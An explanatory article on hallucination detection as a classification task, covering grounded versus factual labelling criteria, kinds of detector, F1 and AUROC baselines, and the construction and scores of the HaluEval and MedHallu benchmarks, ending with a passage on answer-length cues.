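# Hallucination detection as a classification problem: benchmarks, transfer to new data, and fact-checking models as judges

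## What does a hallucination detector classify, and how is it scored?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text is usually fluent but sometimes wrong. For example, it may describe a court case that never happened, or summarize an article with a detail the article doesn't contain. Researchers call such content a hallucination. A hallucination detector is any model or rule that reads generated text and labels it as hallucinated or sound. The model that wrote the text is called the generator. Developers want detectors so that a system can withhold a doubtful answer, warn the reader or check the facts in another source.

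This makes detection a classification problem, like spam filtering, and researchers score it with the same measures. But "hallucination" refers to two different targets, and a detector that does well on one can do very badly on the other.

### Supported, or true?

A text is grounded if a given document supports it, whether or not the document is true. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where the document places them. The answer "Mars" would be grounded, although it is false. *HalluLens* counts the answer "Paris" as a hallucination because the document does not support it, even though it is true.

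The distinction between unsupported and false text predates chatbots. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and counted any span that the article did not support as a hallucination. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not mention the year. They called such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and distortions of the article's content intrinsic ones. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, so for the summarisers of 2020, lack of support was a good sign that an addition was false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) gave true additions their own label.

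The guide is much worse for short factual questions, which many researchers use to test detectors. The reference for these questions is often a name or a date, so almost any full-sentence answer contains more than the reference does. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two criteria by treating an answer as a set of claims. Under faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail that is false. If the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", then "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" are hallucinations under both criteria. A correct answer with a true extra detail is a hallucination only under faithfulness.

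To see how much this matters, they collected 900 answers from three small open models and had an annotator label each one for factual correctness. Seven language models then labelled the same answers. The annotator judged 166 of the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B to be correct. When GPT-5.4 was told to flag anything the reference did not support, it wrongly flagged 110 of those 166 and missed 1 of the 134 hallucinations. When it was told to distinguish claims missing from the reference from claims that contradicted it, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less, from 27 false alarms to 17, and the experiments do not explain why the two models differ. Accurate detail that goes beyond the reference does seem to be a large part of the problem. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell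 from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Even their factual criterion depends on the reference being correct. Under that criterion, "Paris" would count as a hallucination in the Mars example because it contradicts the document. This problem also occurs in practice. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, one of the three question sets behind the 900 answers.

A single benchmark can also mix the two targets. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed models to check answers to questions against world knowledge, but to flag factual content in summaries if it could not be inferred from the document. In their example, a summary states that a chameleon's owners had abandoned it, while an inspector quoted in the article says only that they might have.

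Bang and colleagues propose another reference point, the generator's own training data. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is outdated but, by their definition, not a hallucination. This is a reasonable way to separate invention from ignorance. It is hard to apply because the supporting text could be anywhere in the training data, so they use Wikipedia instead, which most models have probably seen.

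### What goes in and what comes out

A detector receives a question, a candidate answer and sometimes evidence, such as a passage from a search. It returns a label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound, or a score that a threshold turns into a label. When the input includes evidence, the natural target is groundedness, meaning whether the evidence supports the answer. Without evidence, the detector can only judge whether the answer is true, using knowledge from its own training or signs of uncertainty in the generator.

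The reference answer is normally not part of the detector's input. Researchers use it to produce the correct labels, then score the detector against them. GPT-5.4 and the other models in the experiment above had the reference because they were standing in for the human annotator. If a model in that role applies the wrong criterion, the mistake affects the score of every detector evaluated against its labels.

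A single label per answer doesn't show which part is false. "Paris, founded in 1887" and "Lyon" both get a 1, although half of the first answer is correct. A finer version of the task is to mark the false span. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives every token a score, marks those above a threshold, and compares the marked tokens with the annotated ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores entities such as names and dates. Its detector assigns each token a probability, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Entities with insufficient evidence also count as hallucinated, so the detector's target is closer to "unsupported" than to "false".

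### Four kinds of detector

**Prompted judges.** A judge is a language model that follows a written instruction to assess another model's output. Valjakka and colleagues required each judge to return a 0 or a 1 and a confidence between 0 and 1. A judge needs no training data, which makes it the easiest detector to set up. But *HalluScan* (2026) warns that a judge inherits its underlying model's tendency to hallucinate and is expensive to run. Small judges can also pass simple tests but fail on real answers. Llama-3-8B passed all six kinds of control case prepared by Valjakka and colleagues, but missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinations when given the factual instruction.

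Some detectors are fine-tuned classifiers, which are existing models trained further on labelled examples. Many come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The detector takes the document as premise and the answer as hypothesis, and labels the answer hallucinated if the probability of entailment is low. A fact-checking model, trained to classify whether a document supports a claim, can be used in the same way. Such models assess only whether the text they are given supports the answer. Valjakka and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier with the dataset's short reference answer as premise and a cut-off of 0.5. It flagged 155 of the 166 sound answers by Llama-3-8B as hallucinated. Other classifiers mark spans within an answer. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) added one layer to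 the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, which then labels each token of an answer using the question and a retrieved Wikipedia passage as context.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes an early probe that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023, a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that outputs the probability that a statement is true. They trained separate versions on activations from the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and 32nd layers of two 32-layer models to find which layer worked best. Probes need little extra computation because the language model produces the activations anyway, but they require access to its internals, which commercial providers often do not give. They can also detect something narrower than truth. According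 to *Truth is Universal* (2024), a linear probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, while one trained on both carries over to new topics.

Some detectors sample a generator repeatedly and check whether its answers agree, because consistent answers probably rest on something in its training and varying answers are probably invented. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) draws 20 further responses to the same request and has a language model judge whether each one supports each sentence of the original response. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score. Another variant uses an entailment classifier as the judge. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) draws ten answers, groups those that entail each other, and computes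 the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p in the simplest version is the share of answers in a group. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If five name one target for the cancer drug Sotorasib and five name another, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

Repeated sampling treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination, so it can miss a common misconception that the generator repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to errors that vary from one sample to the next. The method also requires at least five extra generations per prompt, according to *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026).

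Some detectors fall outside these groups. The simplest use the probability that the generator assigned to each token it wrote. Manakul and colleagues found these probabilities to be a strong baseline when the provider makes them available.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Zero-shot prompting means giving a model a task with no worked examples in the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues prompted their judges this way. Li and colleagues used judges that had not been fine-tuned, but their prompts included sample questions and answers with verdicts.

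Zero-shot transfer means testing a trained detector on a dataset that was not used to train it. Farquhar and colleagues ran this kind of test on a probe they used as a comparison method, and it performed worse when the training questions came from a different dataset. Azaria and Mitchell ran a milder version, training on five topics and testing on a sixth. Their test is milder because all six topics belong to one collection, so much besides the topic stays the same.

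A paper can therefore call a detector "zero-shot" even if it was trained on many thousands of labelled hallucinations. Manakul and colleagues use a different term, "zero-resource", to mean only that the detector uses no external database.

### Scoring on 100 answers

Test sets such as HaluEval (Li et al.) and MedHallu, which covers medical questions, contain texts with known labels. Suppose a test set has 100 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, and a detector produces the counts below. "Positive" means hallucinated, so a true positive is a hallucination that the detector flagged.

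| | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 25 (true positives, tp) | 5 (false positives, fp) |
| Detector passes it | 25 (false negatives, fn) | 45 (true negatives, tn) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four numbers:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations: tp/(tp + fp) = 25/30 = 0.83.
- Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches: tp/(tp + fn) = 25/50 = 0.50.
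- The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags: fp/(fp + tn) = 5/50 = 0.10.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that it labels correctly: (tp + tn)/100 = 0.70.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn) = 50/80 = 0.625.

An F1 of 0.625 means little without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the all-positive baseline, the trivial detector that labels every text hallucinated. Let b be the base rate, the share of texts that are hallucinations, and n the number of texts. The baseline catches all bn hallucinations, misses none, and wrongly flags the remaining (1 − b)n. Its recall is 1, its precision is b, and

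F1 = 2bn / (2bn + (1 − b)n) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.5 this is 1/1.5, or 0.667. So the detector in the table, which is right 70 times out of 100, has a lower F1 than a rule that ignores its input and is right 50 times. F1 leaves out true negatives, so the 45 sound answers that the detector correctly let through do not raise its score, while its 25 misses lower it.

No other way of guessing has a higher expected F1 than flagging everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) considers a classifier with no information that flags c of n texts, of which a are truly positive. Its expected F1 is 2cb/(a + c), where b is the base rate. This rises with c whatever the base rate, and setting c = n gives 2b/(1 + b) again. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for the wider family of F-scores. On a balanced set, a coin toss gets an F1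 of about 0.5, which is lower than flagging everything gets, so it is too lenient a comparison.

The F1 score of the all-positive baseline rises quickly as hallucinations become more common. Annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected from GPT-3, so flagging every sentence in that set would give an F1 of 0.84. When hallucinations are rare, a detector can have high accuracy without finding any of them. If 4 tokens in 100 are false, a detector that flags nothing is 96% accurate and has an F1 of zero.

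F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If "sound" is the positive class in the table, the detector's F1 becomes 90/(90 + 25 + 5) = 0.75, and the F1 of the rule that calls everything hallucinated drops to zero. A reported F1 is hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the positive class and the base rate.

For detectors that output a score, all of these figures move with the threshold, and the conventional 0.5 is often a poor choice. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 equals half the F1 it achieves, so it can never exceed 0.5. This puts one practical finding in a different light. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* reports better overlap with the annotated spans after lowering the threshold below 0.5, and attributes this to an under-confident model. Overlap in this sense rises and falls with F1, so a lower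 threshold might have helped even if the model's confidence had been exactly right. (The proof concerns counts pooled over a whole dataset, and would carry over only roughly to an average taken answer by answer.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound answer, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0.5. If the detector in the table outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is 0.70. The all-positive baseline gets 0.5 at any base rate, so AUROC ranks these two in the same order as accuracy does. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790,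 compared with 0.687 for the probe.

They describe AUROC as capturing both precision and recall, which is not quite accurate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, whereas precision also depends on the base rate of hallucinations. If 10 of every 100 answers were hallucinations instead of 50, the detector in the table would keep its AUROC of 0.70, but its precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.36.

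## How were HaluEval and MedHallu built, and how did models score?

Researchers need many correctly labelled texts to score a detector. Collecting real mistakes takes a lot of work because someone has to check every answer. HaluEval and MedHallu instead started from questions with known answers, had a language model write a false answer to each one, and labelled it "hallucinated" because the model had been told to make it false. What each benchmark tests therefore depends on the instructions to that model and on the checks that follow.

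HaluEval's published scores are for models available in 2023, and MedHallu's are mostly for models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

### HaluEval's 30,000 false texts

Li and colleagues took 10,000 items from each of three collections: HotpotQA (questions about facts in Wikipedia), OpenDialKG (conversations with supporting facts) and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles with summaries). Every item came with a correct answer, reply or summary, and they had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) write a false counterpart to each.

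The instruction to ChatGPT stated the aim, listed ways to go wrong, and gave worked examples. For questions, ChatGPT could contradict the supplied knowledge, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion that the knowledge did not support. The false answer could be only about five words longer than the correct one. In one example, the question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky and is also known as the Midland Trail. The correct answer, based on the supplied passage, is "U.S. Highway 60", and the sample false answer is "U.S. Highway 70".

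For conversations, ChatGPT had to replace a name or other entity with a similar one, a dissimilar one, or one of a different kind. The sample reply replaces Christopher Nolan with Steven Spielberg as the director of *The Dark Knight*. For summaries, ChatGPT could add true information that the article did not support, invent something, or contradict the article.

ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each text, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after receiving it piece by piece over a conversation. To filter them, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to pick the correct answer from each pair. Their worked examples paired a correct answer with a false one, but both answers in the real pairs were false, so the researchers expected ChatGPT to pick the one that looked closest to the truth. One item that passed the filter asks for the political party of the man who opened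 the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is "Conservative", and the false one is "Labour Party".

Neither step checks that the surviving text is false. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the text's quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complicated instruction, and that the process still needs quality control. Of the 10,000 answers to questions labeled "hallucinated", 5,102 belong to the type that gives too much or too little detail, and an answer that is too general can still be true. The label therefore includes answers with the wrong level of detail as well as false and unsupported text.

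### The 5,000 responses that people labelled

The rest of HaluEval is ordinary ChatGPT responses to user requests, labeled by human annotators. Li and colleagues began with 52,000 requests from the training data of Alpaca, an early open chat model. They sampled three ChatGPT responses to each, measured how similar the three were in meaning, and kept the 5,000 requests with the least similar responses, using the same reasoning as SelfCheckGPT.

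Three annotators judged each response, and the majority decided the label. They marked a response as hallucinated if it contained unverifiable, false or irrelevant material. In one case, a user asked for the oldest photo of a cat, and ChatGPT described a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon" by Antoine Claudet, dated 1840. The annotators marked that description as a hallucination.

They found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%. If the selection worked as intended, this rate overstates how often ChatGPT hallucinated across all of Alpaca's requests, because Li and colleagues had kept the requests that produced inconsistent answers.

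Agreement between annotators was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If about 19.5% of the individual labels were "hallucinated", Pₑ is 0.195² + 0.805², or about 0.69. A kappa of 0.811 then corresponds to agreement on roughly 94% of pairs. Li and colleagues had chosen their thirty annotators for agreement with the researchers' own labels, so a less selected group would probably agree less often.

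### How models scored on HaluEval in 2023

For the three generated tasks, Li and colleagues randomly picked the correct or the false version of each item and asked a model whether the text contained a hallucination, so guessing would be right about half the time. The prompt listed the same kinds of error that ChatGPT had used to write the false texts and included the Zilpo Road question as a worked example. A detector in ordinary use would not be told what kinds of error to look for.

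The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the eleven models. The last row, added for comparison, gives the accuracy of a rule that labels every text as free of hallucinations.

| | Questions | Summaries | Conversations | Human-labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.59 | 58.53 | 72.40 | 79.44 |
| Claude 2 | 69.78 | 57.75 | 64.73 | 75.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.65 | 48.07 | 68.37 | 80.40 |
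| GPT-3 | 49.21 | 51.23 | 50.02 | 72.72 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 49.60 | 49.55 | 43.99 | 20.46 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 6.68 | 20.63 | 17.55 | 9.54 |
| Always "sound" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 80.46 |

The human-labelled column looks like the easiest task because of its base rate. Only 19.5% of those responses contain a hallucination, so a rule that never flags anything is right 80.46% of the time, and none of the eleven models scored higher. Llama 2's 20.46% is close to the score for flagging everything. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues report 86.22% for ChatGPT on the same responses and do not explain the difference.

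Alpaca's 6.68% on questions needs a different explanation. The likely cause is that Alpaca often failed to answer "yes" or "no" and the scoring counted this as an error. If it had given wrong verdicts that reliably, reversing them would make it an excellent detector, which is unlikely.

Li and colleagues also report that ChatGPT failed to recognise 3,109 false answers, 891 false conversational replies and 3,868 false summaries. These counts help separate missed false texts from false alarms, which accuracy combines. If they come from the same run as the accuracy figures, and about half of the 10,000 texts in each task were false, ChatGPT would have missed about 62% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the correct ones. For summaries, it would have missed about 77% and wrongly flagged about 6%. In conversations, it would have missed about 18% and wrongly flagged about 37%,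 making false alarms more common than misses. The corresponding F1 scores are roughly 0.50 for answers, 0.35 for summaries and 0.75 for conversations. The first two are well below the all-positive baseline of 0.667, which comes from labelling every text false.

Li and colleagues say that over half of ChatGPT's misses in each task involved statements that were factually correct but conflicted with the context. This is believable for summaries, because a judge can easily pass a true but unsupported detail if it checks whether the detail is true rather than whether the article supports it. It fits conversations less well, because the error type they describe there replaces an entity with a similar one, which normally makes the reply false. The counts are also inconsistent, since ChatGPT supposedly missed 3,106 summaries with true but unsupported additions, but HaluEval contains only 2,614 of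 them. The tendency is plausible, but we can't estimate its size from these figures.

Three changes to the prompt had very different effects on ChatGPT:

- Li and colleagues supplied facts retrieved from Wikipedia, and accuracy on questions rose from 62.59% to 76.83%. Conversations gained little, going from 72.40% to 73.80%.
- They asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Accuracy on questions fell to 59.58%, while accuracy on summaries rose from 58.53% to 61.21%.
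- They showed ChatGPT the correct text as well and asked it to tell the two apart. Accuracy fell to 49.19% on questions and 49.46% on summaries, which is no better than guessing.

Retrieved facts help because they change the task from judging whether an answer is true to judging whether the facts support it. In the Zilpo Road example, the passage lets a judge compare two numbers instead of having to recall the number of a highway in Kentucky. Even with retrieved facts, ChatGPT got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. Its failure when it had both the correct and the false text is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that the false texts were too similar to the correct ones, but a side-by-side comparison should make a small difference easier to find.

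### How MedHallu produces a false medical answer

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to medicine and added more checks. Its 10,000 questions come from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical abstracts. Experts annotated 1,000 of them. Software produced the other 9,000 by turning paper titles into questions, a method that Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Medmarks*, a suite of medical tests for language models. A physician who reviewed samples of PubMedQA for that suite found some questions that were not proper sentences.

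The procedure has five steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, receives the question, the correct answer and the relevant text from the abstract. It writes a false answer whose length is within 10% of the correct one. It chooses the type of error itself, because this worked better than assigning one.
2. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) each see the question with both answers, but without the abstract, and pick the more factual answer. A false answer passes if it wins enough of these votes.
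3. An entailment classifier checks that the false answer does not simply restate the correct one.
4. If an answer fails either check, GPT-4o mini comments on what gives it away, such as phrasing that sounds artificial. A method called TextGrad uses the comments to revise the answer, which then goes through the checks again.
5. If no version passes after several attempts, the procedure keeps the candidate whose wording is closest in meaning to the correct answer and labels it "easy".

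The votes also determine whether a false answer is "hard" (all three models preferred it to the correct one), "medium" (two did), or "easy" (only one did). Pandit and colleagues say in one place that a false answer needs a majority of the votes and in another that it needs only one. The "easy" tier makes sense only under the second rule. The tiers are similar in size, with "hard" slightly the largest.

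The entailment check works as follows. Let H be the generated answer and G the correct one. The classifier estimates how strongly H entails G and how strongly G entails H, and the check uses the smaller of the two values:

E(H, G) = min(NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H)).

The generated answer H passes if the entailment score E is below 0.75. This check rejects H only if H and the correct answer entail each other, so it tests for a difference in meaning, not for falsehood. For example, if the correct answer is that a drug lowers blood pressure and heart rate, the true answer that it lowers blood pressure would pass. The correct answer entails this one but not the reverse, so E is low. Another check, which uses Llama-3.1, also looks for a meaningful difference. The fallback step is even weaker because it can choose a candidate that failed the entailment check.

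Pandit and colleagues define four types of error:

- **Misinterpretation of the question** gives an irrelevant response. Asked whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, the sample answer describes vitamin C as a water-soluble vitamin with a role in immune function. This type makes up 76% of the dataset.
- **Incomplete information** stays on the topic but leaves out what the question needs. Asked how penicillin treats strep throat, the sample answer is that it kills bacteria.
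- **Mechanism and pathway misattribution** gives a false biological explanation, such as that aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells.
- **Methodological and evidence fabrication** invents studies or statistics. It makes up only 0.5% of the dataset, or about 50 answers.

The sample answers about vitamin C and penicillin don't answer the question, but they contain no false statements, so a detector that looks only for falsehoods would be right to pass them. "Hallucinated" in MedHallu therefore means false or unresponsive, which is broader than either of the two targets in the previous section.

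Other items are closer to what a patient might encounter. One question is whether visual loss from amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. According to the study the question is based on, older people with amblyopia who lose sight in their good eye can recover some vision in the weak one. The false answer is that the loss is permanent unless treatment begins in childhood, and all three voting models chose it over the correct answer.

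### MedHallu's scores with and without the abstract

Pandit and colleagues tested fourteen models under two conditions. In one, they gave the model only the question and an answer. In the other, they also included the text from the abstract. The prompt described the four types of error and instructed the model to return 1 if the answer was hallucinated and 0 if it was factual.

Without the abstract, GPT-4o scored highest, with an F1 of 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the "hard" items. With the abstract, it scored 0.877 overall and 0.811 on the hard items. Pandit and colleagues report that the other general-purpose models averaged 0.533 without the abstract and 0.784 with it. Their individual scores for those nine models average 0.554 and 0.789, which makes the average gain 0.235, compared with the 0.251 they report.

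If half of the answers were false, as the pairing of correct and false answers suggests, the all-positive baseline gets 0.667. GPT-4o is the only one of the fourteen models that beats it without the abstract, and even GPT-4o falls below it on the hard items. This does not mean that the other models were useless. Recall can be worked out from F1 and precision, P, since

recall = F1 × P / (2P − F1),

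and accuracy then follows if half of the answers were false. The table applies this to six models. The F1 scores are from Pandit and colleagues, and the recall and accuracy figures are calculated from their results.

| | F1 without | Recall | Accuracy | F1 with | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.877 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.852 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
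| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.797 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.676 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.416 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.797 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.484 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.424 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Flag everything | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better detectors, because Qwen2.5-3B had a higher F1 than several models two or three times its size. Judging by the calculated figures, its F1 was probably higher because it flagged more answers. Without the abstract, it flagged almost four in five answers and was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B was right about 64% of the time but had a lower F1 because it flagged so few answers.

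For most of these models, the abstract helped mainly by raising recall. Llama3-Med42-8B, a model trained further on medical text, caught 28% of the false answers without the abstract and 75% with it. Its F1 rose by 0.381, the largest gain of any model. Pandit and colleagues state that every model benefited, but OpenBioLLM's F1 fell by 0.060. That model's accuracy seems to have risen slightly, so the drop in F1 may only mean that it flagged fewer answers.

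The four models with medical training gained less from the abstract on average, going from 0.522 to 0.660. Pandit and colleagues think this is because those models had already absorbed the relevant knowledge. If so, they should have outperformed the general models when neither group had the abstract, but overall they did not. More likely, some of them had become worse at following instructions or using a supplied text, though the experiments do not test this.

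The results with the abstract also assume a perfect search, because the models received the same text that Qwen2.5-14B had used to write the false answer. A real system would have to find the right paper first, and its detector would do worse whenever the search failed.

Some of the finer comparisons rest on little evidence. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right on 76.6% of the fabricated-evidence items but only 54% of the incomplete answers. Pandit and colleagues infer that fabrication is easier to detect than a partial truth. They may be right, but the dataset has only about 50 fabricated-evidence items, and the incomplete answers may be hard to flag because many of them are true.

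Scores also varied between versions of the dataset. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an F1 of 0.812 on the full dataset when given the abstract. On a version that Qwen2.5-14B generated from only the 1,000 expert-annotated questions, it averaged 0.679, with a precision of 0.522. These figures imply that it flagged almost every answer in that version as hallucinated.

To find out what makes a false answer convincing, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 candidates for each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Candidates in the same group usually either all won against the correct answer or all lost. For example, one question was whether a well-differentiated form of liver cancer is clinically early cancer, and the study's answer is no. Candidates that wrongly answered yes because the tumours are small won, while those that gave the same answer because of the "high histological grade"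 lost. On average, the winning groups were slightly closer to the correct answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.715 versus 0.696. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but too small to predict which false answers will be hard to detect.

### Letting a detector answer "not sure"

Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". Without the abstract, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 0.619 to 0.762. However, GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-14B on only 27.9%.

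The higher scores can only refer to the answers the models judged. Out of 1,000 answers, half of them false, GPT-4o would give a verdict on 339. At its precision of 0.796, it would catch about 270 of the 500 false answers even if it flagged all 339. If "not sure" counted as a miss, its F1 could not exceed 540/839, or 0.64. The reported F1 of 0.795 therefore leaves out the 661 answers that GPT-4o declined to judge, and a hospital or publisher would still need another way to check those.

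The comparison with the forced-choice score is also difficult because the share of hallucinated answers may have changed. If about two thirds of the answers that GPT-4o chose to judge were hallucinated, flagging all of them would also give an F1 of 0.795. Pandit and colleagues report the response rate and precision but not this share.

Abstaining can still make a model's flags more trustworthy. Qwen2.5-7B gave a verdict on 47.5% of the answers, and its precision rose from 0.737 to 0.946. Other models rarely abstained. GPT-4o mini gave a verdict on 98.4% of the answers, and its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668 even though its F1 rose.

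Supplying the abstract eliminated most abstentions. GPT-4o judged 95.2% of the answers with an F1 of 0.849, slightly lower than the 0.877 it got when it could not abstain. Qwen2.5-14B judged 87.0% and reached 0.888. If a system can find the right source, these results are better than a high score on a third of the cases.

### Newer models

The Medmarks suite from May 2026 is the largest recent test that includes MedHallu. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on up to 30 medical benchmarks. The MedHallu benchmark has 10,000 items. The suite does not include HaluEval's questions, conversations or summaries.

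Warner and colleagues' headline results are win rates averaged across benchmarks, not scores on MedHallu. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of the other models that it beats, with ties counting half. Larger benchmarks get somewhat more weight in the averages. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tasks with checkable answers, at 0.663, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.640. MedHallu has less than a tenth of the weight in these averages, so a high win rate is weak evidence that a model detects hallucinations well.

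MedHallu's average score across models was at most 0.831, the highest average that Warner and colleagues report for any benchmark with checkable answers. They also compared levels of reasoning effort in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. More reasoning improved results on almost every benchmark. The exceptions they name are PubMedQA and one part of Med-HALT, another medical hallucination test, so scores on MedHallu probably improved too. In 2023, by contrast, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on HaluEval's questions.

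Medical training also looks more useful than it did in MedHallu's original tests. MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on. But the win rate covers the whole suite, so the gain could come from exam questions rather than better hallucination detection.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* page, which covers 13 models on 2,000 items from a release of the medical test suite MedHELM, marks the benchmark as saturated. This normally means that the strongest models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. An average of 0.831 or lower in Medmarks is compatible with saturation because it includes many small models, some with only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

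## Do the scores reflect recognition of false content or of surface cues?

A detector can score well without recognising false content if a benchmark's false answers also differ from its correct ones in length or wording. Such surface cues are a risk in benchmarks like HaluEval and MedHallu because their correct and false answers have different authors.

### Length in HaluEval and MedHallu

HaluEval's false answers are usually longer than its correct ones. In the question-answering task, a rule that flags every answer longer than 27 characters as false is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.59% for ChatGPT, which read both the question and the answer.

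The gap arises because the two kinds of answer have different sources. The correct answers come from HotpotQA and are mostly names, dates or short phrases, usually under 25 characters. ChatGPT's false answers are typically around 50 characters. Li and colleagues limited a false answer to about five words more than the correct one, but five extra words would more than double the length of an answer like "U.S. Highway 60". The length rule still makes mistakes. For example, it would classify "Labour Party", the false answer in the Royal Spa Centre example, as correct.

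With the best cut-off for each task, a rule based on length alone gets 82.6% on conversations and 67.4% on summaries, compared with 72.40% and 58.53% for ChatGPT. The two length scores may be swapped, because their cut-offs are 284 characters for conversations and 100 for summaries, and a news summary is normally longer than one line of conversation. If they are swapped, ChatGPT did slightly better than the length rule on conversations and much worse on summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that HaluEval's hallucinated texts tend to be longer, including in these two tasks.

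Finding the best length cut-off requires labelled examples, and ChatGPT had only a few in its prompt. A prompted judge has little basis for inferring that long answers are usually false, and ChatGPT's score suggests that it made little use of length, so the cue probably didn't inflate the 2023 scores much. The cue is a bigger problem for detectors trained on HaluEval. They could reach about 93% accuracy on new HaluEval questions by learning to estimate length, and this would be easy to mistake for fact-checking ability. For a trained detector, 93.3% is therefore a better baseline on this task than the 50% expected from guessing.

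Some evidence suggests that prompted judges use the content. ChatGPT did better on the questions when given retrieved facts, and most models did better on MedHallu when given the abstract. The answers were the same with and without the added text, so their length and style can't explain the improvement. Some of the improvement could still have come from a cruder comparison, such as counting the words an answer shares with the abstract.

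MedHallu should be less open to the length cue because Pandit and colleagues say that each false answer is within 10% of the length of the correct one. But all three of the sample items they print break this rule:

| Question | Words in correct answer | Words in false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do mitochondria help remodel lace plant leaves? | 65 | 29 |
| Do routine lab markers distinguish two liver diseases? | 39 | 21 |
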